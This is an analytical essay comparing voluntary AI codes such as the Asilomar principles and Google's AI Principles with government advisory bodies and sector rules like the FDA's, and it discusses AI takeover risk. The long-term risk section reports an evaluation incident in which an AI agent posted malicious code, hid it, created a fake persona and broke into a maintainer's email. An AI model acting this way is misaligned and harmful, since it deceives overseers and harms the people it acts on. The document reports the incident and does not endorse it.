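# Voluntary AI self-governance compared with government advisers and sector rules

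## Voluntary codes, government advisers and sector rules: what each one is

Many kinds of text govern artificial intelligence (AI), but only some are law. Since 2017, researchers and companies have written their own rules, first as short lists of principles and later as safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a company states which of its models' abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it applies in response. Over the same period, governments have appointed expert advisers, but they have mostly relied on existing agencies to make binding rules for the fields they already supervised, such as cars, medicine or finance.

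Self-governance means rules that researchers or companies write for themselves and may change or drop without breaking a law. A sector-specific rule is a requirement for AI in one field of use, which that field's regulator enforces. Many arrangements fall between these two, and their names are a poor guide to their legal power. For example, a "code" may be a regulation or only a statement on a web page, and a "commission" may be able to fine companies or only to advise ministers.

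### From promise to law

Most existing arrangements use one of six instruments. The table orders these from texts that people write about their own conduct to law. Legal force does not increase steadily in that order, because a company that breaks its own promise may face a deception case, while a government can ignore its advisers without legal consequence.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
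|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' statement | The scientists and others who sign it | Nobody in law | Criticism from colleagues |
| Company principle | The company | The company, for as long as it keeps the text | Bad publicity; a deception case if the company misled customers |
| Voluntary commitment to a government | Companies and officials, usually together | The companies that signed, politically | Public embarrassment; possibly the same deception case |
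| Advice to a government | An advisory body that the government appoints | Nobody | Nothing |
| Agency guidance | The regulator | Neither the companies nor the regulator | Nothing in itself; the company must still meet the underlying law |
| Binding rule | A parliament, or an agency using powers from a parliament | Everyone in the field it covers | Fines, seizure of products, court orders |

Legal force is only one way to compare these texts. Lawyers call the non-binding ones soft law, and *Soft law 2.0*, a global review of such texts for AI, identifies flexibility as their main advantage. Any organisation can start or amend one, and it can precede regulation, complement it or substitute for it. The drawback, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), is that officially only reputation and public scrutiny push a company to follow through, and outsiders may not be able to see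 whether it has. Statutes and regulations are backed by courts and penalties but are hard to change once in place.

### An invented example: software that reads X-rays

Suppose that a small American company builds software that looks at X-rays of the wrist and marks places where the bone may have broken.

Some years earlier, two hundred radiologists and computer scientists at a conference signed a statement saying that software should help doctors and never replace their judgement. The company's founders did not sign. Even a signatory could build a fully automatic tool next year and face no consequence beyond social awkwardness.

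The company then publishes its own principle that it will test every version on patients of all ages before release. The company wrote this principle and can withdraw it, but until then it has some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against businesses that deceive their customers. According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, the agency has told companies that sell access to AI models to honour commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". If the company tests only on adults but still advertises that it tests on all ages, its offence is deceiving customers. The FTC would have a much weaker case if the company had openly withdrawn the promise first.

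Next the health secretary invites the company and four rivals to sign a pledge to report every missed fracture within thirty days. This is a voluntary commitment, a public promise with no legal penalty of its own. A company that reports late risks official displeasure and perhaps bad press. A law firm's commentary, *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, argues that the FTC could also pursue broken pledges of this kind, including those that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. However, the companies made those pledges to a government, and the FTC would need to treat them as promises to consumers. The FTC is at least using its power to act against consumer deception. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts an AI system's outputs for undisclosed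 purposes.

Missed fractures continue, and the government appoints a panel of radiologists, engineers and patients. After a year, the panel recommends that makers test such software in at least three hospitals. The company has tested in only one, but it has broken no rule, because an advisory body can only make recommendations. An agency or a parliament decides whether to adopt, change or ignore each recommendation.

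Under the U.S. Code, the function of federal advisory committees "should be advisory only", and the official or agency concerned makes the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* includes commissions, councils, task forces and boards in this category, and their recommendations may concern statutes, regulations, grants or other policy. When Congress creates such a committee, the U.S. Code tries to protect the quality of its advice by calling for a fair balance of viewpoints among the members and for safeguards against undue influence by special interests or by whoever appointed them.

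In the example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, puts the three-hospital idea into guidance. Guidance is a regulator's published account of how it reads the law and what evidence it expects. *Good guidance practices* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the FDA's procedure. For an important document, the agency normally publishes a draft and invites comments. It can also take the draft to an advisory committee, but it writes the final version itself. The guidance binds neither the public nor the FDA, and it cannot use words such as "must" or "required" except to describe an existing legal duty.

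So the company may offer a different kind of test if it satisfies the statute and regulations. It will probably use three hospitals anyway. FDA staff may depart from guidance only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement, so a company that follows it knows roughly how they will respond. Elsewhere, compliance with a non-binding text can be a formal condition for public support or subsidies. *Is Japan's AI governance really soft*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, gives the example of contractual guidelines from Japan's agriculture ministry.

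The last step is a binding rule, and here the invented tool has a real counterpart. The FDA's *Product Classification* database has an entry for software that detects fractures on medical images. It belongs to class II, the middle of three risk classes, and its maker must notify the agency before selling it and show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The regulation itself is in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The maker must:

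- describe the algorithm and its limitations;
- test the software alone, on images representative of typical patients;
- show that clinicians find and diagnose more accurately with it than without it, using test readers whose training and experience match those of the intended users;
- state on the labelling when the software may fail, for example on poor images.

The FDA's *Technological Medical Advancements LLC* (2025), a warning letter to a maker of medical lasers, lists seizure, injunction and civil money penalties among the possible consequences of ignoring such duties. The letter is also evidence that enforcement can be slow. FDA inspectors recorded thirteen failings at the firm in February 2020 and fourteen more in 2021, and the agency was still warning the firm in September 2025.

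Binding rules are also slow to change. The FDA proposed moving the class III products among these image-reading tools to the less strict class II in May 2018 and issued the final order in June 2025, according to Carey's *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*. A rule can leave some room for products to change later, though. Under an order in the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), makers of certain imaging software document in advance their planned changes and the methods for checking them, and may then make those changes under the authorised plan.

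### Models that have no single use

The X-ray rule depends on intended use. The FDA treated the lasers as medical devices because the firm intended them for diagnosing or treating disease, and it used the firm's brochures as evidence of how broad that intended use was. Once a use is fixed, a regulator knows which patients belong in the test, who will read the output and what counts as an error.

A general-purpose model, such as those behind the well-known chatbots, offers no such starting point. The same model may summarise a contract, write software and comment on a photographed X-ray, and its maker may not have advertised it for any of these uses. Most of the entries in the fracture regulation then cannot be filled in, because there is no defined patient population, reading protocol or intended user whose training the test readers could match.

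A sector regulator can tie its judgement closely to a product's specific use, as the FDA did in April 2026 when it refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from review under certain conditions. Carey reports the agency's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency said that many aspects of developing software for one radiological task may not carry over to another. Even software that finds a suspicious spot needs different evaluation methods from software that scores a spot the doctor has already picked out. The FDA also pointed out that, over several years, it had first put on hold every application that it eventually cleared under one product code, for reasons that included poor performance testing or results. Often the maker already had an earlier authorisation.

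Organising regulators by use makes sense because people who know a clinic know which errors are easy to miss there. That reasoning is hard to apply to a model with thousands of uses. If a company builds a fracture detector on top of a general-purpose model, the FDA can examine the detector, but the model's other uses fall to other agencies or to none.

Some harms fall outside every regulated sector. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported an incident that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described to an audience in Toronto. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second persona to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email. The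 incident involved no patient, driver or borrower, so no regulator of medicine, cars or banking would have had a reason to investigate.

Some regulators work across fields. The FTC can pursue a company in almost any trade, but it polices unfair or deceptive conduct, a narrower matter than whether a model is safe. The European Union's AI Act places some duties directly on the makers of general-purpose models. The gap is widest for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because their makers are often the first to learn what they can do.

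### Long-term risk

Long-term risk is the risk of severe and possibly irreversible harm from highly capable AI, with loss of human control as the central example. Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described such a loss as an "AI takeover", in which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do today (recorded in *Driverless*, Wells, 2026). In his description, anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

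A takeover differs from the X-ray case because it would be irreversible. A regulator can have a faulty medical device withdrawn, and the next version can be better, but after a takeover nobody would be able to order a recall.

The name dates from when such systems looked remote, but it now describes a kind of harm, however soon that harm might come. In November 2026 Christiano said that he saw a high risk of a takeover within three years. At the same event, according to Field, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton conceded that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, is closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knows how to ensure that it stays under control. A week later Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, stressing that he was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover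 risk next year at about 10%*). In the interview behind that report, Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) summarised his view as being that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that the world could be approaching a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The AI Security Institute, which had briefed him, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

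These statements are judgements, because there is no record of past takeovers from which anyone could calculate 10%, and Burnham was partly relaying what the heads of AI companies had told him. The true odds may be far lower. But a researcher on an AI company's board and a head of government both speak of the danger as near, so calling it "long-term" can no longer mean that it is far off.

### Six questions for every case

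A page of principles and a federal regulation have little in common on the surface. The same six questions make them comparable.

1. Who wrote it? The authors may be the people whose conduct the text concerns, their critics, or officials with a mandate from voters.
2. What does it require? "Test on images representative of typical patients" is something that a company can visibly fail to do. "Be safe" leaves much more room for argument.
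3. Who checks? It may be the company itself, a regulator, or an outside party that sees non-public information, which makes the check an external audit. Often it is nobody.
4. What happens on breach? The penalty on paper is half of the answer, and the other half is whether anyone has ever applied it.
5. How can it be changed? A company can rewrite a web page in an afternoon, for better or worse. The FDA's reclassification took seven years, more than twice the period that Christiano was talking about.
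6. Does it reach long-term risk? A text can be precise, binding and well enforced and still have no bearing on loss of control. The rule for fracture software is one of these.

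## The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and use AI. More than a hundred researchers, company founders, lawyers, economists and philosophers worked on them in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, organised the meeting. FLI now also publishes an index grading AI companies on safety. The principles are a researchers' statement, so they are not legally binding.

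Future of Life Institute staff began by reading existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and listing the opinions they found on how to manage it. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they then condensed the list by looking for overlaps, surveyed the invited guests and revised the draft heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the draft, adding new principles and sometimes producing several competing versions of one. The organisers then surveyed all participants on every version. Each principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of them.

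With that threshold, about a dozen objectors could block a sentence, which favoured wording that almost nobody minded. Supporters could still have doubts. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with the one on future AI capabilities, but was bothered by what it seemed to imply.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then opened the list for signature. *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) shows 5,720 signatures, including 1,797 from AI and robotics researchers. Signatories include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. People sign by adding their names on a web page. The text includes no provision for checking what signatories do afterwards or for penalising them.

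### What the principles cover

The first five principles, headed "Research Issues", concern the research community. Its goal should be to create beneficial intelligence, and funders should pay for work on how to achieve that. Researchers should talk to policymakers, trust one another and avoid racing.

The next thirteen, "Ethics and Values", cover safety, privacy, human control, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. Some are fairly concrete. Under one, an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit, so a court that relied on an unexplainable sentencing tool would clearly breach it. Others have gaps. Blue and Hogan (2024) point out in *Getting democracy wrong* that the privacy principle gives people rights over the data they generate but does not address data that others collect about them.

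The last five principles cover "Longer-term Issues". One is that people must plan for catastrophic or existential risks from AI, and reduce them, in proportion to their expected impact. That was a strong demand for 2017, but it does not specify who should estimate the impact or do the planning.

### What would break them

Four of the principles apply most directly to the development of very powerful AI, and it is hard to say what conduct would violate any of them.

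The principle on race avoidance reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The drafters seem to have had in mind conduct such as a laboratory cutting its testing from eight weeks to one because a rival is about to launch. But they did not specify any standards, so the laboratory can reply that one week meets its own. Cooperation also takes at least two parties, so a laboratory whose rivals refuse to talk can hardly be the only one at fault. Racing is a collective action problem in which all would gain if everyone showed restraint, but each has a reason not to do so alone, and the principle does not change those reasons.

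The capability caution principle is that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". A company might breach it by skipping a test for deception because its staff feel sure that no model could deceive them. An outsider would learn of the breach only if someone had written the assumption down. In comments published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories also disagreed about the principle's purpose. Weld feared that it would distract from nearer problems such as job losses, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted researchers to assume that AI would become maximally capable and to prepare for that.

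The principle on recursive self-improvement comes closest to a rule. It is one of only three principles that use the word "must", and it requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. A laboratory that let a system rewrite its own training code with no monitoring and no means of stopping it would be in breach. However, the principle covers only systems "designed" to improve or copy themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that developers already use AI to automate major parts of safety work and oversight internally. A company could automate its research in the same way, one task at a time, without anyone designing a self-improving system.

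Finally, the common good principle would allow superintelligence only if it serves "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefits everyone, not just a single country or organisation. A government that openly built it to dominate its neighbours would breach the principle. A company that built it for profit would say that humanity benefits too, and the principle contains no test, such as a limit on profits or a share in control, to settle the matter. The clearest evidence of who benefits would come only once the system existed, when it may be too late to act.

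### The 1975 conference on recombinant DNA

Asilomar was already famous because scientists' restraint there did turn into working rules. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague warned him that the result might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg held off. By 1973 others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until an international conference had assessed the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. All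 scientists observed it, including the many who protested.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, with several lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether and how to resume recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes working groups disagreeing about the hazards and an evening when lawyers alarmed the scientists by talking about negligence suits, which made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. They voted as the lunch bell rang on a final statement that allowed research to resume with safeguards. Only four or five opposed it, among them James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure.

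The next steps have no parallel in the AI case. The following day, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research, held its first meeting and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed in 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary good practice up to protective clothing, showers on exit and airlocks, whose presence an inspector can check. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

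As an advisory body, the committee could only make recommendations. The guidelines had force because the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold its support. Legislators proposed several laws during the 1970s, but none passed. The guidelines included a process for amending them, and the NIH relaxed them once experience suggested that the dangers were small.

The moratorium probably also helped by giving scientists a reason to accept conditions, since they wanted to resume their work. The hazard was also narrow enough to agree on. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) credits the moratorium's success to shared norms in a relatively small community and to a discussion confined to technical safety. Genetic engineers also work with cell cultures and other physical things that a regulator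 can control, whereas AI developers produce digital files.

In 2017 AI had none of these advantages. Nobody had stopped work, private companies did much of the development, and no agency was ready to adopt the principles the next day. Some of this was foreseeable. The 2015 announcement *New report* shows that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, had already commissioned a study of whether the popular story of 1975 was true and what it might teach about AI. According to Blue and Hogan, participants at a reunion in 2000 had concluded that the original model no longer suited even biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had grown so strong. Berg later wrote that "it will simply be too late" once corporate scientists dominate a field.

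A case from biology itself supports this. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from gene-edited embryos, against national regulations and public warnings from scientists. Vermeer notes that other researchers had known and had not stopped him. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and a review found that many resembled the classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that this resemblance should not reassure people, because medicine has support for its principles that AI development lacks.

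Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and their companies' main fiduciary duty is to shareholders. Doctors can also draw on centuries of argument about what a good doctor does. Scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study forced them to revise their standards, and the American Medical Association's code is now highly detailed. Ethics committees and professional boards apply those standards to difficult cases. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, whereas a computing association can at most expel a member, who may carry on working.

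People with opposed politics can all sign a call for "fair" AI because each reads the word differently, and the disagreement appears only when someone has to build a system. Mittelstadt therefore warned against treating a high-level compromise as agreement on what to do. The "widely shared ethical ideals" of Asilomar are open to the same criticism.

Hospitals are under financial pressure too, but Mittelstadt argued that strict regulation prevents them from putting money ahead of patients. If so, principles work in medicine largely because the law backs them, and his argument supports adding law more than it counts against principles. He proposed independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police, though he thought stronger accountability was unlikely in the near term.

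The comparison fits long-term risk less well. A doctor's duty is to a particular patient, but losing control of AI would harm everyone, including people who never used the product. Developers would need a duty to the public, which is harder to define and which no individual client could enforce.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

Experiments can test one part of this argument. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 11 short stories about dilemmas at work to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The topics included collecting user data, reporting problems and taking code home. For each story, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

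All the participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers split them into two groups at random. They told 90 participants (34 students and 56 professionals) that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and the other 78 (29 students and 49 professionals) that it rested on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. The second group also saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the 11 stories, among students or professionals. Dropping the two students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result.

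One story resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw a code of ethics were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it. Knowledge of the real case seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, and the other students were significantly more willing.

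The experiment does not show that codes are useless. The comparison group had also heard that their employer valued ethics, so the study measured only what the ACM's text added to that. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and the sample could have missed a modest effect. On the story about reporting problems, 71% of professionals with the code chose the first option, against 59% without it, a gap that could be due to chance in a sample this size. Some earlier experiments in other fields did find fewer unethical choices when a code was present. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may reconcile these results. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes did have an effect when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them, but nobody enforces the Asilomar principles.

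### Setting the agenda

Defenders can reply that such a list can put a subject on the agenda and give people who disagree a common vocabulary, and that changing individual decisions was never its main use. Even Mittelstadt accepts that principles help focus public debate, and he credits medicine's principles with giving doctors a shared moral language.

On 30 August 2018 California's legislature unanimously backed the 23 Asilomar principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), but the endorsement gave no agency anything to enforce. Google and other companies published principles of their own. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Can AI Be Virtuous* (2020), Jessica Fjeld, who led a comparison of such documents, said that companies, governments and advocacy groups were converging on general themes. It is uncertain how much of this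 convergence began at Asilomar, because the institute had started from existing reports, and later authors may have drawn on the same ones.

Blue and Hogan agree that the principles set an agenda, but think it was the wrong one. In their view, the principles promoted longtermism, a movement that gives great weight to protecting future generations from catastrophe, and drew attention away from present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. They also object that the conference was invitation-only and that prominent critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent.

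The charge that the principles divert attention is overstated, since more than half of them concern matters such as privacy, liberty and prosperity. The dangers that Blue and Hogan considered speculative have also become more tangible. Casper and Mindermann describe AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge for safety testing today. The objection to the guest list is stronger, because the researchers and company founders who attended had no mandate to define the good of all humanity.

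### From research priorities to calls for a ban

Researchers have signed many more texts since the Asilomar principles, and the demands have changed. In January 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an FLI letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The letter was aimed at the research community, as the 2017 principles largely were.

In March 2023 FLI published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter drew 31,810 signatures and cited the Asilomar principle that people should plan carefully for advanced AI. The proposed pause was the nearest equivalent to Berg's moratorium, but it failed. According to Vermeer, even many of the people who wrote and signed the letter ignored it. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind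 and Anthropic joined researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An analysis for the California State Assembly quotes the statement, which does not commit its signatories to any action.

Later texts made specific requests of governments. In October 2023 FLI and the campaign group Encode Justice called for three US policies under the heading of AI licensing. The most detailed list of demands came a year later, in the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among scientists. The statement asks states to agree on registration of advanced models and to require regular testing and independent audits. Developers of models above set capability thresholds would have to make a safety case, a quantitative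 argument that could convince other scientists that the design is safe. The statement also suggests that states give AI engineers an individual duty to protect the public interest, like that of doctors or lawyers. Such a duty would supply part of what Mittelstadt had found missing.

FLI's own position also hardened. The 2017 principle on the common good allowed the development of superintelligence for the right purposes. In a statement that FLI dates to September 2025, signatories called for a ban on developing it at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 106,000 people have signed. In February 2026, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that safety should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and urged lawmakers to put red lines into law.

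Researchers' public demands have moved towards government action, but they did not begin with researchers binding themselves. Unlike the biologists in 1974, nobody who signed in 2015 or 2017 gave anything up. Anyone can sign FLI's letters, so the signature counts do not show that AI researchers as a group changed their minds. Individual careers are better evidence of continuity. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tegmark all signed the Asilomar principles and sat on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus of July 2026.

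That text partly returns to the approach of 2015. In it, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out priorities for safety research and stated that it was "not a policy document". A companion report has ten principles for AI agents, some of them more concrete than any of the Asilomar principles. Under "least privilege", for instance, an agent receives only the permissions its task requires. But Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for the companies that should be using them.

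## Google's AI Principles and other corporate codes

The signatories of the Asilomar principles gave up nothing by signing. Google, by contrast, had reportedly agreed to let a Pentagon contract lapse before it published its AI Principles in June 2018, and it had managers who could apply them to products and deals. For a few years the principles affected which work the company took on. In February 2025, Google removed the most specific promises from them.

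### Project Maven and the 2018 text

Google developed some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The petition had more than 4,000 signatures, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Pichai published Google's AI principles on 7 June.

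Google described its AI Principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Their seven objectives are that AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, remain accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be made available only for uses that fit these aims. Google would judge a use by its main purpose, how easily someone could adapt the technology to do harm, whether others already offered it, how large its effect would be and how closely Google was involved. A custom-built targeting system would therefore get more scrutiny than an image-recognition tool that anyone could rent.

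Google then listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies intended for ends that breach broadly recognised rules of international law or human rights.

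The first of these was a weak exclusion, because Google would still proceed if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons clause was firmer but depended on a system's main purpose. It may not have ruled out Maven itself, because software that sorts drone footage has a different main purpose, even if an officer later uses its output to choose a target. The principles also did not settle what responsibility a developer keeps once it no longer controls a dual-use technology, a question the ethicist Irina Raicu raised in a comment reported on Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018). Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

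Google could visibly break its promise not to build weapons, unlike most of the Asilomar principles. Its principles cover long-term risk only briefly. Google promised to test some systems in constrained environments and to keep its AI under "appropriate human direction and control", but it did not discuss what to do if a system became hard to control.

### Reviewers inside the company and a council outside it

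Google described its review process in December 2018. A central team first assessed a product or deal, senior specialists from several fields advised on it, and a council of executives handled the hardest cases. The company said it had completed more than a hundred reviews and had decided, for the time being, not to sell a general-purpose facial recognition service. Two months earlier, it had dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some of the required government certifications.

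These decisions count against the charge of ethics washing, the practice of publishing ethical principles to look responsible or delay regulation. Google would not have given up a chance at so large a contract if its principles were only for show. But every reviewer worked for Google, and outsiders learned of a refusal only when the company chose to announce it.

In March 2019, Google announced a panel of outside advisers, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times that year. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her positions on transgender rights and immigration, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

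The council could have advised Google but not vetoed its decisions. Still, staff pressure, which had helped produce the principles, helped end the only outside scrutiny of them. Google had made this outcome more likely by choosing the members itself, without any process that its critics had reason to respect.

### The revision of February 2025

Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the four exclusions were still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. Google replaced them on 4 February. The Jersey Evening Post (2025) quoted the main new passage, under which Google would use human oversight, due diligence and feedback to align its work with several broad aims.

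| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | No such technology, unless benefits substantially outweigh risks | A general weighing of benefits against foreseeable risks |
| Weapons | None whose main purpose is to injure people | No specific pledge |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific pledge |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence "to align with" them |

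James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, gave the reasons in a blog post. They wrote that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018, from a niche subject to a technology in general use. They also pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security, among other things.

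The first reason explains why Google would want to review an old document, but it doesn't justify dropping the weapons pledge, since a company can keep a widely used technology out of weapons. The second is a serious argument for military work, because a democracy whose suppliers all refuse it may end up weaker than a rival that can compel its own. It is a much weaker argument for dropping the surveillance pledge, which had excluded only surveillance that broke international norms.

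*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), by the US privacy group EPIC, objected that Google had replaced its commitments with vague language that would let it pursue sensitive uses. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks before the change. The timing is suggestive but does not establish a motive.

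Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, recounts replying internally that this could not be true of a revision Hassabis had himself announced. Hassabis is partly right, because the 2018 text already included the weighing of benefits and risks. According to Claw Times, relaying a Business Insider report, a DeepMind vice president told staff in January 2026 that this weighing was the "north star" for judging defence partnerships. In 2018, however, the exclusions applied in addition to the weighing, and without them a high enough estimate of the benefits can justify any use.

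### Google's military work since the revision

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", according to more than 400 pages of paperwork that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff powered by Google's model Gemini. Its daily users rose from 80,000 at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the platform in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

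Much of this is office work that the 2018 text might have allowed. The harder case is the classified agreement that Google signed in April 2026. According to Turner, the Pentagon had pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Google signed after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and the government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

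The contract is not public, and accounts of its terms differ. Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), relaying the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reported that the deal excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Turner says that it contained no binding concession to employees who had raised ethical concerns. Both accounts could be accurate if the contract names those uses as unwanted but gives Google no power to prevent them. Secrecy adds to the problem, because a company can hardly weigh the benefits and risks of uses it is not allowed to see. For this reason, employees argued in a letter, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, that the only guarantee was to "reject any classified workloads".

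More than 600 employees signed that letter. In May, DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise over the military contracts, according to a headline on Fortune's *DeepMind* page. Turner left on 9 June, and a Google director resigned over the contracts the same month (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* covered two more departures in October. The agreement remained in place throughout. Internal review may still stop particular projects, since Google reportedly withdrew from bidding for a military drone contract in 2026 after an ethics review.

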